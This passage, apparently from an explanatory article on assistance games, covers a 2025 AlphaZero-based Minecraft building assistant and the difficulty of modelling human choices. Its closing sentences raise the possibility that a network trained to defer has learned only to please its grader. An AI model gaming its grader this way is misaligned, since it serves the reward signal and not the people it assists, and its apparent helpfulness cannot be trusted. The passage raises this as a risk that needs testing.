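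Computation was also an obstacle for a long time, because the machine has to plan over every goal the person might have. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used a method based on AlphaZero to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were an enormous number of possible goals. With the assistant's help, people needed fewer actions to finish a house. The finished structure in a building game shows what the person wanted, but goals are rarely so clear elsewhere.

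Both approaches also need a model of how people choose rewards and actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to the Boltzmann model applies here, since people make systematic errors that a machine could mistake for preferences. If the machine is a neural network, it also has to be trained to play the assistance game. A network that scores well by deferring to people may have learned to help them, or it may have learned to do whatever its grader rewards, so it needs the same tests as any other trained agent.
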